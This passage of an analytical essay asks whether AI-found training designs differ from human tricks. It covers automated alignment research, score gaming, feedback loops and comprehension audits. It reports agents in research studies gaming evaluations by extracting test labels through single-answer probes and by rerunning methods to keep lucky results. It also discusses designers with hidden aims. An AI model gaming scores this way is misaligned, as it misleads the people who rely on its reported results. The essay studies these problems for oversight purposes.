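The conditions differed for people and agents. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents invented new ones and could request unlimited scores on the test set, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made it in effect a validation set. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on tasks the agents had not worked on, the best method recovered 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, which was still twice the human result. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics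 but made the student worse on code.

The methods themselves are elaborate but not mysterious. One that scored 0.93 teaches a model to judge which of two answers is better:

1. It searches the larger model's internal activations for a direction that separates good answers from bad ones, without using any labels.
2. It compares the result with the teacher's labels and draws more training examples from the cases where both agree.
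3. After a first round of training, it makes small random changes to the weights and moves toward those that make the model more confident and more consistent.
4. It repeats all this 16 times from different random starts and averages the predictions, leaving out the extremes.

In the third step, the method shows the model the same two answers in both orders and multiplies its consistency by its confidence to get a score. A model that prefers answer A with probability 0.8 should still do so after the swap. If it does, its consistency is 1, its confidence is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and its score is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If its probability for A falls to 0.4 after the swap, its consistency drops to 0.6 and its score to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A model that always answers 0.5 is consistent but scores zero because its confidence is zero.

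Wen and colleagues singled out another method, Overlap Density, as alien. It keeps the half of the training examples that do best on four measures: whether the teacher's label is predictable from the larger model's internal representation, whether similar examples have the same label, whether there are many similar examples, and whether the teacher was moderately sure. The last preference is unusual, because the obvious choice would be the examples the teacher was most certain about. But the reasoning is simple, since very confident labels may rest on a shortcut and very uncertain ones are mostly noise.

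The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models, and it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so nobody has shown that the 0.97 method fails on that model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* therefore slightly overstated the failure when it reported that the results had vanished in production.

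This method allows for the teacher's labels being wrong. Suppose that, before training, the larger model gives A a probability of 0.8 of being better than B, and a teacher that is right 60% of the time picks B. The odds for A are then 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.32 to 0.12, so A remains the better guess at 73%. The calculation helps only if the larger model's initial prediction is informative. On the production data, that prediction was too weak and the method failed. Because Wen and colleagues understood how the method works, they had a specific suspicion about the cause: they may have elicited the prediction in too simple a way.

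### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that wrote them and favored the better groups.

Some agents extracted the correct labels from the scoring system. They changed only one test answer and checked whether the score rose, which would mean the new answer was correct. Others trained the same method from many random starts, kept the network that scored best by luck, and built the next round on it. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified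 the hacks.

Getting a high score by extracting labels has no close counterpart in the history of batch normalization or warmup. Researchers did overstate results and choose lucky runs, but batch normalization did speed up training, whereas extracting labels isn't a training method. Reading the method is usually enough to catch the difference, which is one practical reason to want readable designs.

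Wen and colleagues write that the agents' ideas remain understandable so far, and that checking them takes much less time than inventing them would. But if people reward agents only for results, they expect later ideas to be hard to verify, and they worry that science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". Anthropic's summary calls this possibility "alien science". The five methods that Wen and colleagues published don't yet resemble it.

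### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including flattery, deception and seeking power. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor in each attempt. A method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved every one. The evaluation also rejected methods that damaged general ability.

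The results held up better than the first study's. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best AI-found method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. They add that the agents' figure, the best of roughly 150, is "biased upwards".

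The 1,601 methods from all the runs stayed close to published work. For flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another, mostly with a standard technique. A language model rated the novelty of the winning methods at 39 out of 100 for flattery and 42 for power seeking, close to the 36 and 41 it gave the human ideas. When agents had to meet a novelty requirement, the ratings rose above 60. Of the two resulting methods, one did much better in a separate behavioral test and the other did worse.

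Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and a monitor checked the paper against the code. This makes the methods readable and prevents an agent from inventing a reason afterward. A reason written in advance can still be wrong, as internal covariate shift was as an explanation for batch normalization.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a better score by chance, and these reruns were the only cheating attempts that ranked near the top. People who train networks do this too, often without considering it cheating.

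The team also let Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a stronger result on a frontier model than the attempt on Sonnet 4, but the 65% is probably somewhat too high because the same audit was used to guide the search.

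### Compared with human tricks at adoption

The strangest published designs come from a company's own report, doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026). An agent watches a network during training, looks for things the network fails to learn, and inserts small programs as new layers. While the network processes an input, one of these layers computes how the activations should change and corrects them. On a set of classical algorithms, such layers raised accuracy from 33% to 79% on problem sizes missing from the training data. doubleAI calls the layers alien, and they are unlike anything in a standard Transformer. Because they are short programs, people can read them more easily than weights, but it is harder to understand how the rest of the network comes to depend on them.

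| AI-found design | Did it hold at larger scale? | Levels of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Attention multiplier (Karpathy's agent) | Yes, as one of about 20 changes | Readable and largely explained |
| Gated paths (Xu and colleagues) | Yes, with small gains on new tests | Readable; explained in part |
| Context-First DeltaNet (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, with a much smaller gain in retrieval | Readable; plausible account, partly tested |
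| Layer arrangements (Pepe and colleagues) | Yes, at a billion parameters | Readable; not explained by the scores |
| Molecular networks (Wijaya) | Unknown beyond small networks | Readable; bounded in part |
| Collision detector (Li) | A different network won on a second dataset | Readable; main choice easy to explain |
| Learning from a weak teacher (Wen and colleagues) | No clear gain for the one method tried | Readable; bounded in part |
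| Fixes for ten failures (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, up to 4.7 times the size | Readable; close to known methods |

The evidence for AI-found designs is weakest on replication, because nearly all of it comes from the teams that ran the searches. But batch normalization also began with only its inventors' results and an untested explanation, and warmup and branch multipliers began with even less. By that standard, the published AI-found designs are at least as well understood as human tricks were when they were adopted, and the attention multiplier and Context-First DeltaNet are better understood. Most of the AI-found designs have mattered less so far, since few people have built on them.

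The published cases may not be typical. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best recipes secret, and researchers are more likely to write about a design they can describe. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to run loops like his on training code orders of magnitude longer than 630 lines. Outsiders can't tell whether the changes agents make there would be much harder to read or would be simple fixes like the one for the forgotten multiplier.

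## Do AI-found designs differ from human tricks in kind or only in degree?

The published AI-found designs resemble human tricks, and some people see nothing new in them. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write that some observers regard the use of AI in AI research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools", like writing in a modern programming language instead of machine code or using a spreadsheet instead of paper. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that the risks of automated research are "qualitatively different" from those of human research, and that the field shouldn't treat automation as a continuation of current practice.

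AI-found designs differ from human tricks in degree if they have more or less of something those tricks already had, and in kind if they have something those tricks lacked. People can handle a difference in degree, at least up to a point, by doing more of the checks they already use. Those checks may not work for a difference in kind, however often people apply them.

### The case for continuity

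The argument that nothing important has changed has five premises:

1. People found their tricks largely by trial, and AI systems also find designs by trial.
2. People adopted those tricks because scores improved, and they adopt AI-found designs for the same reason.
3. At the time of adoption, nobody had a tested explanation of most designs of either sort.
4. Both sorts arrive as code that people can read.
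5. Designs that match in these respects call for the same level of understanding, unless some further difference matters.

If all five hold and no further difference matters, AI-found designs need no more explanation before use than batch normalization had in 2015.

The first four premises are roughly true of the published cases. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned their way to batch normalization from a theory, but the theory was wrong, so people learned no more from the reasoning than they would have from a lucky guess. The fourth premise may be false for designs that companies keep secret. People disagree mainly about the fifth, because of its last clause.

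Medicine has a similar precedent in the diabetes drug metformin. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), points out that millions of people have taken it over some 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter doesn't think this justifies trusting AI-generated science, because metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. But the trials did most to protect patients, and an AI-found drug could go through the same trials. Metformin is therefore better evidence than Carter allows that AI-found designs differ from human tricks only in degree, provided that someone runs the equivalent of the trials on them.

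The comparison with programming languages is weaker. Programmers rarely read the machine code their compiler produces. They can trust it because the language definition specifies what the code should do, so any departure is a bug. No such definition exists for a training recipe, which only has to raise a score. The comparison fits better when an agent codes an experiment that someone else designed than when the agent chooses the design itself.

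### More output than people can read

Lermen's best-known figure is the ratio of what AI agents doing research could write to what people could read. A current model on recent hardware produces about 1,000 tokens per second, so 10,000 agents would produce 10 million per second, or nearly a trillion a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day. If a token counts as a word, the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if that continues, the ratio would reach about a million by 2030.

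The estimate generously assumes that the agents are rarely idle and have enough computing power for their experiments. But even if it is a hundred times too high, there would still be a hundred times more to read than people could manage.

A more serious objection is that the estimate counts everything the agents write, most of which is reasoning, logs and failed attempts. Karpathy's agent kept only about 20 of its 700 changes. People wouldn't need to read all of this material, just as human researchers don't read one another's notebooks. If a clear description of a finished design takes 1,000 words, Lermen's thousand readers could read about 86,000 descriptions a day, so reading about the results would not cause delays.

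The estimate applies better to supervision. If an agent retrains the same method from many random starts and submits the luckiest network, the design looks ordinary, and people can discover the problem only from the record of the agent's attempts. Lermen expects people to rely on automated summaries of such records, which would have to leave out all but one part in 10,000. Studies of other kinds of automation have found that people who watch a reliable automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds.

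### How large the backlog gets

Reading a design takes minutes, but explaining one has taken years. A formula from the study of queues shows what happens when designs arrive faster:

unexplained designs in use = new designs per year × average years until someone explains one.

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. The four-year figure is the delay for branch scaling, one of the shorter delays in the human record.

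| New designs per year | Average time to an explanation | Unexplained designs in use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 years | 20 |
| 500 | 4 years | 2,000 |
| 500 | 5 months | about 200 |
| 500 | 15 days | about 20 |

If there were 500 designs a year instead of five, researchers would have to explain each one in about 15 days to keep the backlog the same size.

The second row is too optimistic in assuming that the delay stays at four years, which requires researchers to explain 500 designs a year once the backlog has settled. If they can still explain only five, the backlog grows by 495 a year. Starting from 20, it also reaches 2,000 after four years, but then keeps growing.

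In another respect, the row is too pessimistic, because people also stop using designs. If a better design replaces each of the 500 after a year, no more than 500 are in use at once, whether or not anyone has explained them. Developers of large language models mostly stopped using dropout, for example, though researchers had explained it by then. Retiring a design doesn't entirely remove the problem, because later designs may have been tuned to work with it.

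A backlog of 2,000 unexplained designs isn't necessarily dangerous. The field has done well with a handful of unexplained tricks, and most of the harm came from limits nobody had looked for, such as failures with small minibatches. But the field found those limits because thousands of people used the same few methods for years. If each of 500 new designs gets a hundredth of that attention, ordinary use will expose fewer of their failures.

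### Can AI speed up the explaining?

If AI systems produced both designs and explanations ten times as fast, there would be 50 new designs a year, each explained after about five months, and the backlog of unexplained designs would stay at 20.

Explanations of human tricks were delayed partly by neglect, which gives some hope that AI-found designs could be explained sooner. An agent could run a test like Bjorck and colleagues' comparison at matched learning rates within days of finding a new method. A case like Adam's advantage on language models, which remains unexplained after years of study, would be harder.

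The best evidence that people can shorten the time needed to understand an AI-found design comes from physics. Rana Adhikari's team at the California Institute of Technology used software to search for a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, which sense tiny changes in the length of laser paths several kilometers long. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025) quotes Adhikari calling the first results "really not comprehensible by people". The team simplified them and then spent months working out why the design was better. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometer ring before the light reached the detector. This probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that existing detectors would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive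 with this design.

The physicist Mario Krenn, who created the first version of that software, had the same trouble with designs for experiments on entangled light particles. Understanding one usually took weeks (Krenn and Champion, 2026, *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*). Krenn's group then turned to a philosophical account by Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without exact calculation. The group designed a new program, Theseus, to support this kind of understanding. It represents an experiment as a graph of points and connecting lines and removes every unnecessary part. According to *Scientific American*, the physicists needed days or weeks to make sense of designs from an earlier program, MELVIN, but could understand those from Theseus almost at once. In one case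 they immediately saw why a solution worked and extended it to more complex kinds of entanglement.

The time needed to understand the results fell from weeks to minutes because people changed what the search produced, not because a second AI explained the results. The same approach could work for training recipes. A search could drop every change whose removal doesn't hurt the score and return the shortest recipe that keeps the gain.

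Deep learning is harder, however, for two reasons. Quantum optics has an exact theory, so software can calculate whether a part is necessary, but testing whether part of a training recipe is necessary requires a new run without it, and the result is noisy. Adhikari's team could also use an existing theory that fit the strange design, while most training tricks have no such theory.

Quanta Magazine describes an AI-generated formula for the density of dark matter clumps that fits the data better than a human-made one. Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who worked on it, said it was "lacking the story about how you get there". The formula is readable but unexplained, and the same is partly true of batch normalization.

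Lermen argues that AI systems improve fastest at work with a clear score. The argument is about AI safety research, but it also gives a reason to expect explanations of deep learning tricks to fall behind their discovery. A network's speed and accuracy can be measured directly, while the value of an explanation depends on whether it survives tests that no one has thought of yet. A language model can write a plausible account of a new trick in a minute, but internal covariate shift was also a plausible account of why batch normalization works, and later experiments undermined it.

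### Designs made of many dependent changes

A single trick is easy to test by removing it, but a recipe of many small changes is harder to test because the effect of each change may depend on the others. Suppose two changes prevent the same failure, and the network scores 90% with either or both and 80% with neither. Removing just one leaves the score at 90%, so the usual ablation, which removes one change at a time, makes both look useless. Batch normalization and small multipliers on the residual branches overlap in much this way in very deep residual networks.

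The number of possible tests grows fast. For a recipe of 20 changes, about as many as Karpathy's agent kept, at five minutes per run:

| Test | Runs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each change alone | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Remove each pair | 190 | 16 hours |
| Try every combination | 1,048,576 | 10 years |

Changes in human recipes also interact, and researchers took five years to notice how batch normalization affected residual branches. AI-found recipes may contain more changes, but the changes interact in the same way.

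Automation also makes the remedy easier to carry out. Testing all 190 pairs would have taken fewer runs than Karpathy's search. An agent can run these tests overnight, so a team that skips them does so by choice.

Unlike a human designer, a search has no built-in preference for simplicity. People tend to drop ideas they can't describe to a colleague, while a search keeps whatever raises the score. Adhikari complained that the first detector designs had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". Every human trick in the record met the lowest level of understanding, which is that someone could state what the trick did. A recipe too tangled for anyone to do that would differ in kind, but none of the published training recipes has come close.

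### Nobody to ask

Someone who spends a year on a method learns more than the resulting paper contains. They know which variants failed and which settings need careful tuning, and they often have tacit knowledge, a sense of what will work next that they can't put into words. When an AI agent finds a design, perhaps nobody has that tacit knowledge.

Having no human inventor to consult is a smaller loss than it sounds. Inventors' intuitions have been a poor guide to why their tricks work, as with batch normalization, and most of the thousands of people who used these methods never spoke to the inventors. Agents also leave a complete record of their failed attempts, which human researchers rarely do, and Chen and colleagues required their agents to write down reasons before seeing any results.

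A written reason may not be the real one, though. Lermen cites evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determines its answer, and that the mismatch is worse in larger models. Some researchers are also training models to reason in lists of numbers instead of words. An agent's notes are therefore a more dependable record of what it tried than of why.

Chess offers the most direct test of whether people can pick up such a sense from a machine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted patterns from AlphaZero's internal activations that represented chess concepts, and chose puzzle positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters tried some of these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and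 then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, though the instruction failed to convey one of the concepts. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain may be one extra puzzle solved. The players all saw AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. Still, four of the world's best players solved new puzzles after instruction without any verbal explanation, which is roughly how an apprentice picks up tacit knowledge.

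Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes two doubts about extending this from chess to science. It is hard to judge how completely the grandmasters understood the concepts, and science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Deep learning may have one, though. People could predict which of two training recipes will do better, then check with a short run. Someone who got better at this after studying an agent's experiments would have learned something, even if they couldn't explain it.

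The evidence from Go, where AI overtook people in 2016, is less encouraging. Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that expert players made better moves after superhuman programs became available. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who trains with such programs, argues in a 2025 blog post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, that the same data show hardly any effect on human play. Players have had free access to these programs since 2017, so if the blogger is right, they learned little from years of seeing better moves.

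Some of what makes a machine strong may also be unusually hard to express in human terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%.

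All of these studies concern knowledge stored in a network's weights. An AI-found recipe is written as text, so people can use and test it without sharing the intuition that led to it. For a training trick, the main effect of having no human inventor is slower follow-up work, because nobody has a sense of which variants seem promising.

### When the product improves the designer

Batch normalization improved image classifiers, which are not used to develop training methods. A design that improves a language model also improves agents built on that model, and those agents may then find further designs. Lermen writes that this "differs in kind" from earlier progress, in which computing power grew exponentially but researchers didn't become smarter or faster.

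Lermen's simple model gives the rate of improvement as

dC/dt = kC,

where C is an AI system's ability to do AI research and k is a constant. Greater ability brings faster improvement, so C grows exponentially. With k = 0.69 per year it doubles annually, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 in four years. If researchers of fixed ability added one unit a year instead, it would only reach 5.

The mechanism is new, because the system being improved also does the improving, but exponential growth is not. The computing power of AI laboratories has doubled every seven months, and better methods have halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight. Lermen calculates that together they double effective computing power every 3.7 months. The equation also predicts a constant doubling time, so it can't by itself produce the accelerating growth that worries people most. Growth would accelerate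 only if each gain in ability brought a more than proportional gain in speed.

How strong that mechanism can become depends on what it leaves untouched. Lermen mentions slow experiments, limited data, hardware supply and ideas that get harder to find. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which the automation of AI research could develop:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the work, each gain speeds up the next, and human understanding of the research falls toward zero.
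- **Fizzle:** automation increases, but the results are too small to drive further gains, and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** the parts that AI can't do limit the whole. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be at most five times as fast.
- **Expanding pie:** progress repeatedly requires new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central even if research speeds up greatly.

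The workshop participants didn't agree on which was most likely. Toner and colleagues add that new evidence may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that don't fit its view. If a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, one person sees a basic limit and another sees poor software that someone will soon fix.

A weak form of the loop already exists, since the leading companies use their best models to help build better ones. In one experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of a stronger model. The loop affects understanding even if it never leads to an explosion. A fault in batch normalization would not have impaired the judgment of the people testing it. But when an AI system adopts a faulty design for its successor, the fault becomes part of the next designer and of any judge built from the same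 model, so later results come from a system the fault has already affected.

### A designer with aims of its own

Besides seeking the truth, the inventors of human tricks wanted to publish, beat a benchmark or help their employers, and these aims led to overstated results and reports of lucky runs. But people knew about these motives, and rival groups had strong reasons to expose mistakes.

An AI system's aims are harder to know than a human researcher's. Several participants in the CSET workshop worried that advanced systems might acquire undesirable goals, either by accident during training or because someone put them there. Toner and colleagues call this concern more speculative than the loss of oversight. A system with such goals could propose a design that improves the score but has a hidden flaw that serves them.

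Rerunning an experiment on new data helps researchers discount luck and carelessness in human results, because neither adapts to the new test. A designer trying to get its design to pass might adapt, which would change what a good score means. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the agents that extracted test labels showed a mild version of this by finding new ways around each fix. They were pursuing only the score they had been given, so their behavior isn't evidence of hidden goals. None of the published designs shows evidence of a deliberately hidden flaw either.

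Another AI system could inspect the design, but Lermen objects that this works only if that system's own goals are sound, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

### What a machine can check

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. After 88 hours, the agents found a case in which the equations predict an infinite velocity. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proof as correct but borderline incomprehensible. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

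That proof is less readable than any published training trick, but there can be more reason to trust it. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and the result then holds for every case the theorem covers. The outcome of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. A mathematician can therefore accept a result from an untrustworthy author without understanding the proof, as long as the formal statement means what people think it means.

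A claim that a trick improves training is a prediction about networks that nobody has trained yet. If the trick works in 100 runs out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to runs like the ones tested, so it may not hold for a larger model or a different kind of data.

Designs for physics experiments fall in between. Krenn's student Soren Arlt found an arrangement for entangling photons that looked so odd that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The group checked it with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a team in China built it and confirmed that it worked. Krenn's group could check the design before it was built because quantum theory predicts what such an apparatus will do. Deep learning theory can predict only a few quantities, such as how the best learning rate changes with network width.

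Human tricks have always lacked such a check too, so this isn't a difference between human and AI designers. But without one, success in mathematics is poor evidence that people can safely skip understanding in deep learning. The designer's aims also matter more for a training recipe than for a proof, because the recipe's scores come from tests that the designer may have influenced.

### Which differences are of kind

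| Difference | Kind or degree | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number and speed | Degree, but the backlog may never stop growing | Simple arithmetic; the actual number of designs inside companies is not public |
| Many dependent changes | Degree, as long as people can read the recipe | Good: human recipes interact too, and agents can run the ablations |
| No inventor with a tacit sense | Kind, with small consequences so far | Inventors' explanations often failed; grandmasters learned some concepts from AlphaZero |
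| The product improves the designer | Kind | The loop exists in a weak form; experts disagree about how strong it can get |
| A designer with unknown aims | Kind, if such aims exist | Agents have gamed scores; no published design shows a hidden aim |

Most of the designs that AI systems have published therefore differ from human tricks only in degree. The attention multiplier, for example, doesn't become less reliable just because an agent thought of it.

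The case for a difference only in degree is weaker when the designs are used to build the next AI researcher, particularly if the system that proposed them also helped to test them. Lermen is right that this situation has no human precedent. But this feedback loop is a stronger reason to see a difference in kind than the volume of text, which is the most striking part of Lermen's argument. A thousand times as many independent, readable designs would mostly require a thousand times as much testing, which agents could help with. If the system that produced those designs also supplied the tests, people couldn't interpret the scores.

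## What should people be required to understand about an AI-found design?

Anyone who requires that a design be understood has to decide who must understand it, which aspects of it, and for what purpose. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), understanding that is enough for one person or purpose may not be enough for another. An engineer who copies a warmup schedule needs its formula. A manager about to spend millions on a training run with that schedule also needs to know when it fails, but neither of them necessarily needs to know why it works.

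In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make the most specific proposal so far. Independent examiners would question the people responsible for a piece of research at an AI company. If those people couldn't explain their work, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on it.

### An oral examination for research teams

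A comprehension audit tests people rather than software. The auditors choose a contribution, meaning a unit of work that someone is accountable for and that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or an experiment with its conclusions. The person is accountable however much of the work AI did. Someone who let an agent change a training program on its own, as Karpathy did, would have to answer for all of the roughly 20 changes it kept.

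The auditors first study the code, experiments and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram, and ask questions for perhaps ninety minutes. The team can use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to analyze it or to compose answers. For each important aspect of the work, at least one team member must be able to answer questions, but nobody has to know everything.

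| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, behavior of the code, research process | Detailed answers, including edge cases and the reasons for decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge of the results, how the team got them, and any anomalies |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of the model's behavior | No more than the rest of the industry understands |

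A detail from Goyal and colleagues gives an idea of what the top tier would involve for warmup. They multiplied the learning rate by 32 to suit their larger minibatches. A programmer might multiply the prediction error by 32 instead, which looks equivalent. But with weight decay of strength λ and a gradient g, the new weights are

w − 32ηλw − 32ηg if the learning rate is 32 times as high, and  
w − ηλw − 32ηg if the error is.

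The second version decays the weights 32 times too slowly. The network still trains, so the mistake is hard to notice, though the network's final accuracy may suffer. A team that made this mistake and couldn't explain the difference could fail an audit. Spotting the mistake doesn't require a theory of why warmup works.

For root causes, the bottom tier does not require contributors to "exceed the level of understanding of deep learning that prevails in the industry". This already makes the human record the standard. Auditors in 2015 couldn't have failed the batch normalization team for lacking a tested explanation, because the industry didn't have one either. Auditors would have to treat an AI-found design the same way.

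This makes the audits feasible, but it also ties the standard to whatever the industry knows at the time. If companies come to depend on thousands of unexplained designs, which is possible under the backlog calculation, the industry's general level of understanding will fall, but teams will still pass the audits.

The boundary between the tiers is also less clear than it appears in the table, because the top tier covers the reasons for design decisions. Ioffe and Szegedy placed batch normalization before the nonlinear function instead of after it because they expected the values there to have a more symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, which normalization could keep stable. An auditor who asked about the placement would have received a well-informed answer based on a theory that later failed. The team would still have passed, since Bodkin and colleagues don't count errors of scientific judgment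 as failures of comprehension.

### Grades and consequences

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. A single critical gap means failure. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited.

In the first, a team has built software that runs many fine-tuning experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says the software excludes any run that stops early. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a crashed run could win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether that has ever happened. The team fails, although colleagues reviewed every code change and all the automatic tests passed.

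In the second case, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, repeats the run with a new random seed and reports only the second result. The engineer can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, and admits when questioned that nothing justifies leaving out the first run. This team passes, with a recommendation to analyze errors more rigorously.

Bodkin and colleagues are deliberately lenient here because people who expect punishment for poor judgment will hide it. But most of the cheating attempts by Chen and colleagues' agents also involved repeating a run until the result looked right. An audit could therefore pass a team that understands its AI-found design well but has overestimated how good it is.

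After a failure, the company must pause every release, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have checked the fix. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses the authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected systems. A team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The company may not discipline individuals over the result.

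### What 17 audits can detect

Auditors can't examine everything, so they take a sample. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail and the auditors choose n at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 25%, each audit has a 75% chance of landing on a contribution that passes. The chance that 17 in a row do so is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075, so the auditors find at least one failure with a probability of 99.2%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits per quarter as a modest budget. It works much less well when failures are rarer:

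| Share of contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.2% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |

The formula holds only if the auditors recognize every failure they meet. If they notice only half, the rate at which they find failures drops from 25% to 12.5% per audit, and the chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits drops to about 90%.

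Finding one failure is also much easier than finding them all. If a company produces 500 contributions in three months and a quarter of them would fail, 17 audits will typically catch four of the 125. The audits would show that the company understands less and less of its own research, but most of the designs that nobody understands would remain in use.

No AI company has tried the scheme. Regulators already test what nuclear reactor operators know, but those tests concern machines whose principles people understand well. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. They concede that a pilot without any failures could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors asked the wrong questions.

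Their evidence that people's attention is being spread more thinly comes from 2,135 public code repositories of organizations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, but on almost three times as much code. People still reviewed roughly 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, so a count of reviews would not have shown the decline in comments per line. However, comments are only a rough measure of understanding, and work inside the leading companies may differ.

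### Other kinds of proof

The idea behind such audits comes from Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. They argue that people who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to check it, and that nobody notices until something unusual happens and human oversight suddenly fails. They call the least understanding that still allows real oversight the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can test an output beyond asking whether it sounds right, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and call for help. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another.

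Lin and colleagues would accept only performance without AI assistance as proof of understanding. One of their tests for software engineers is to plant a fault and see whether the engineer can diagnose it. For batch normalization, an examiner could plant the faulty gradient calculation that made its inventors' early models blow up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise holds that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening inside it.

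Some evidence suggests that understanding decays. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI use impaired developers' understanding of a programming library they were learning. The claim that oversight collapses suddenly has less support. Lin and colleagues give a plausible mechanism, but they report no measurement of where the threshold lies, and they leave it to each field to say what people must know. A field can still set a minimum standard of understanding even if oversight turns out to decline gradually.

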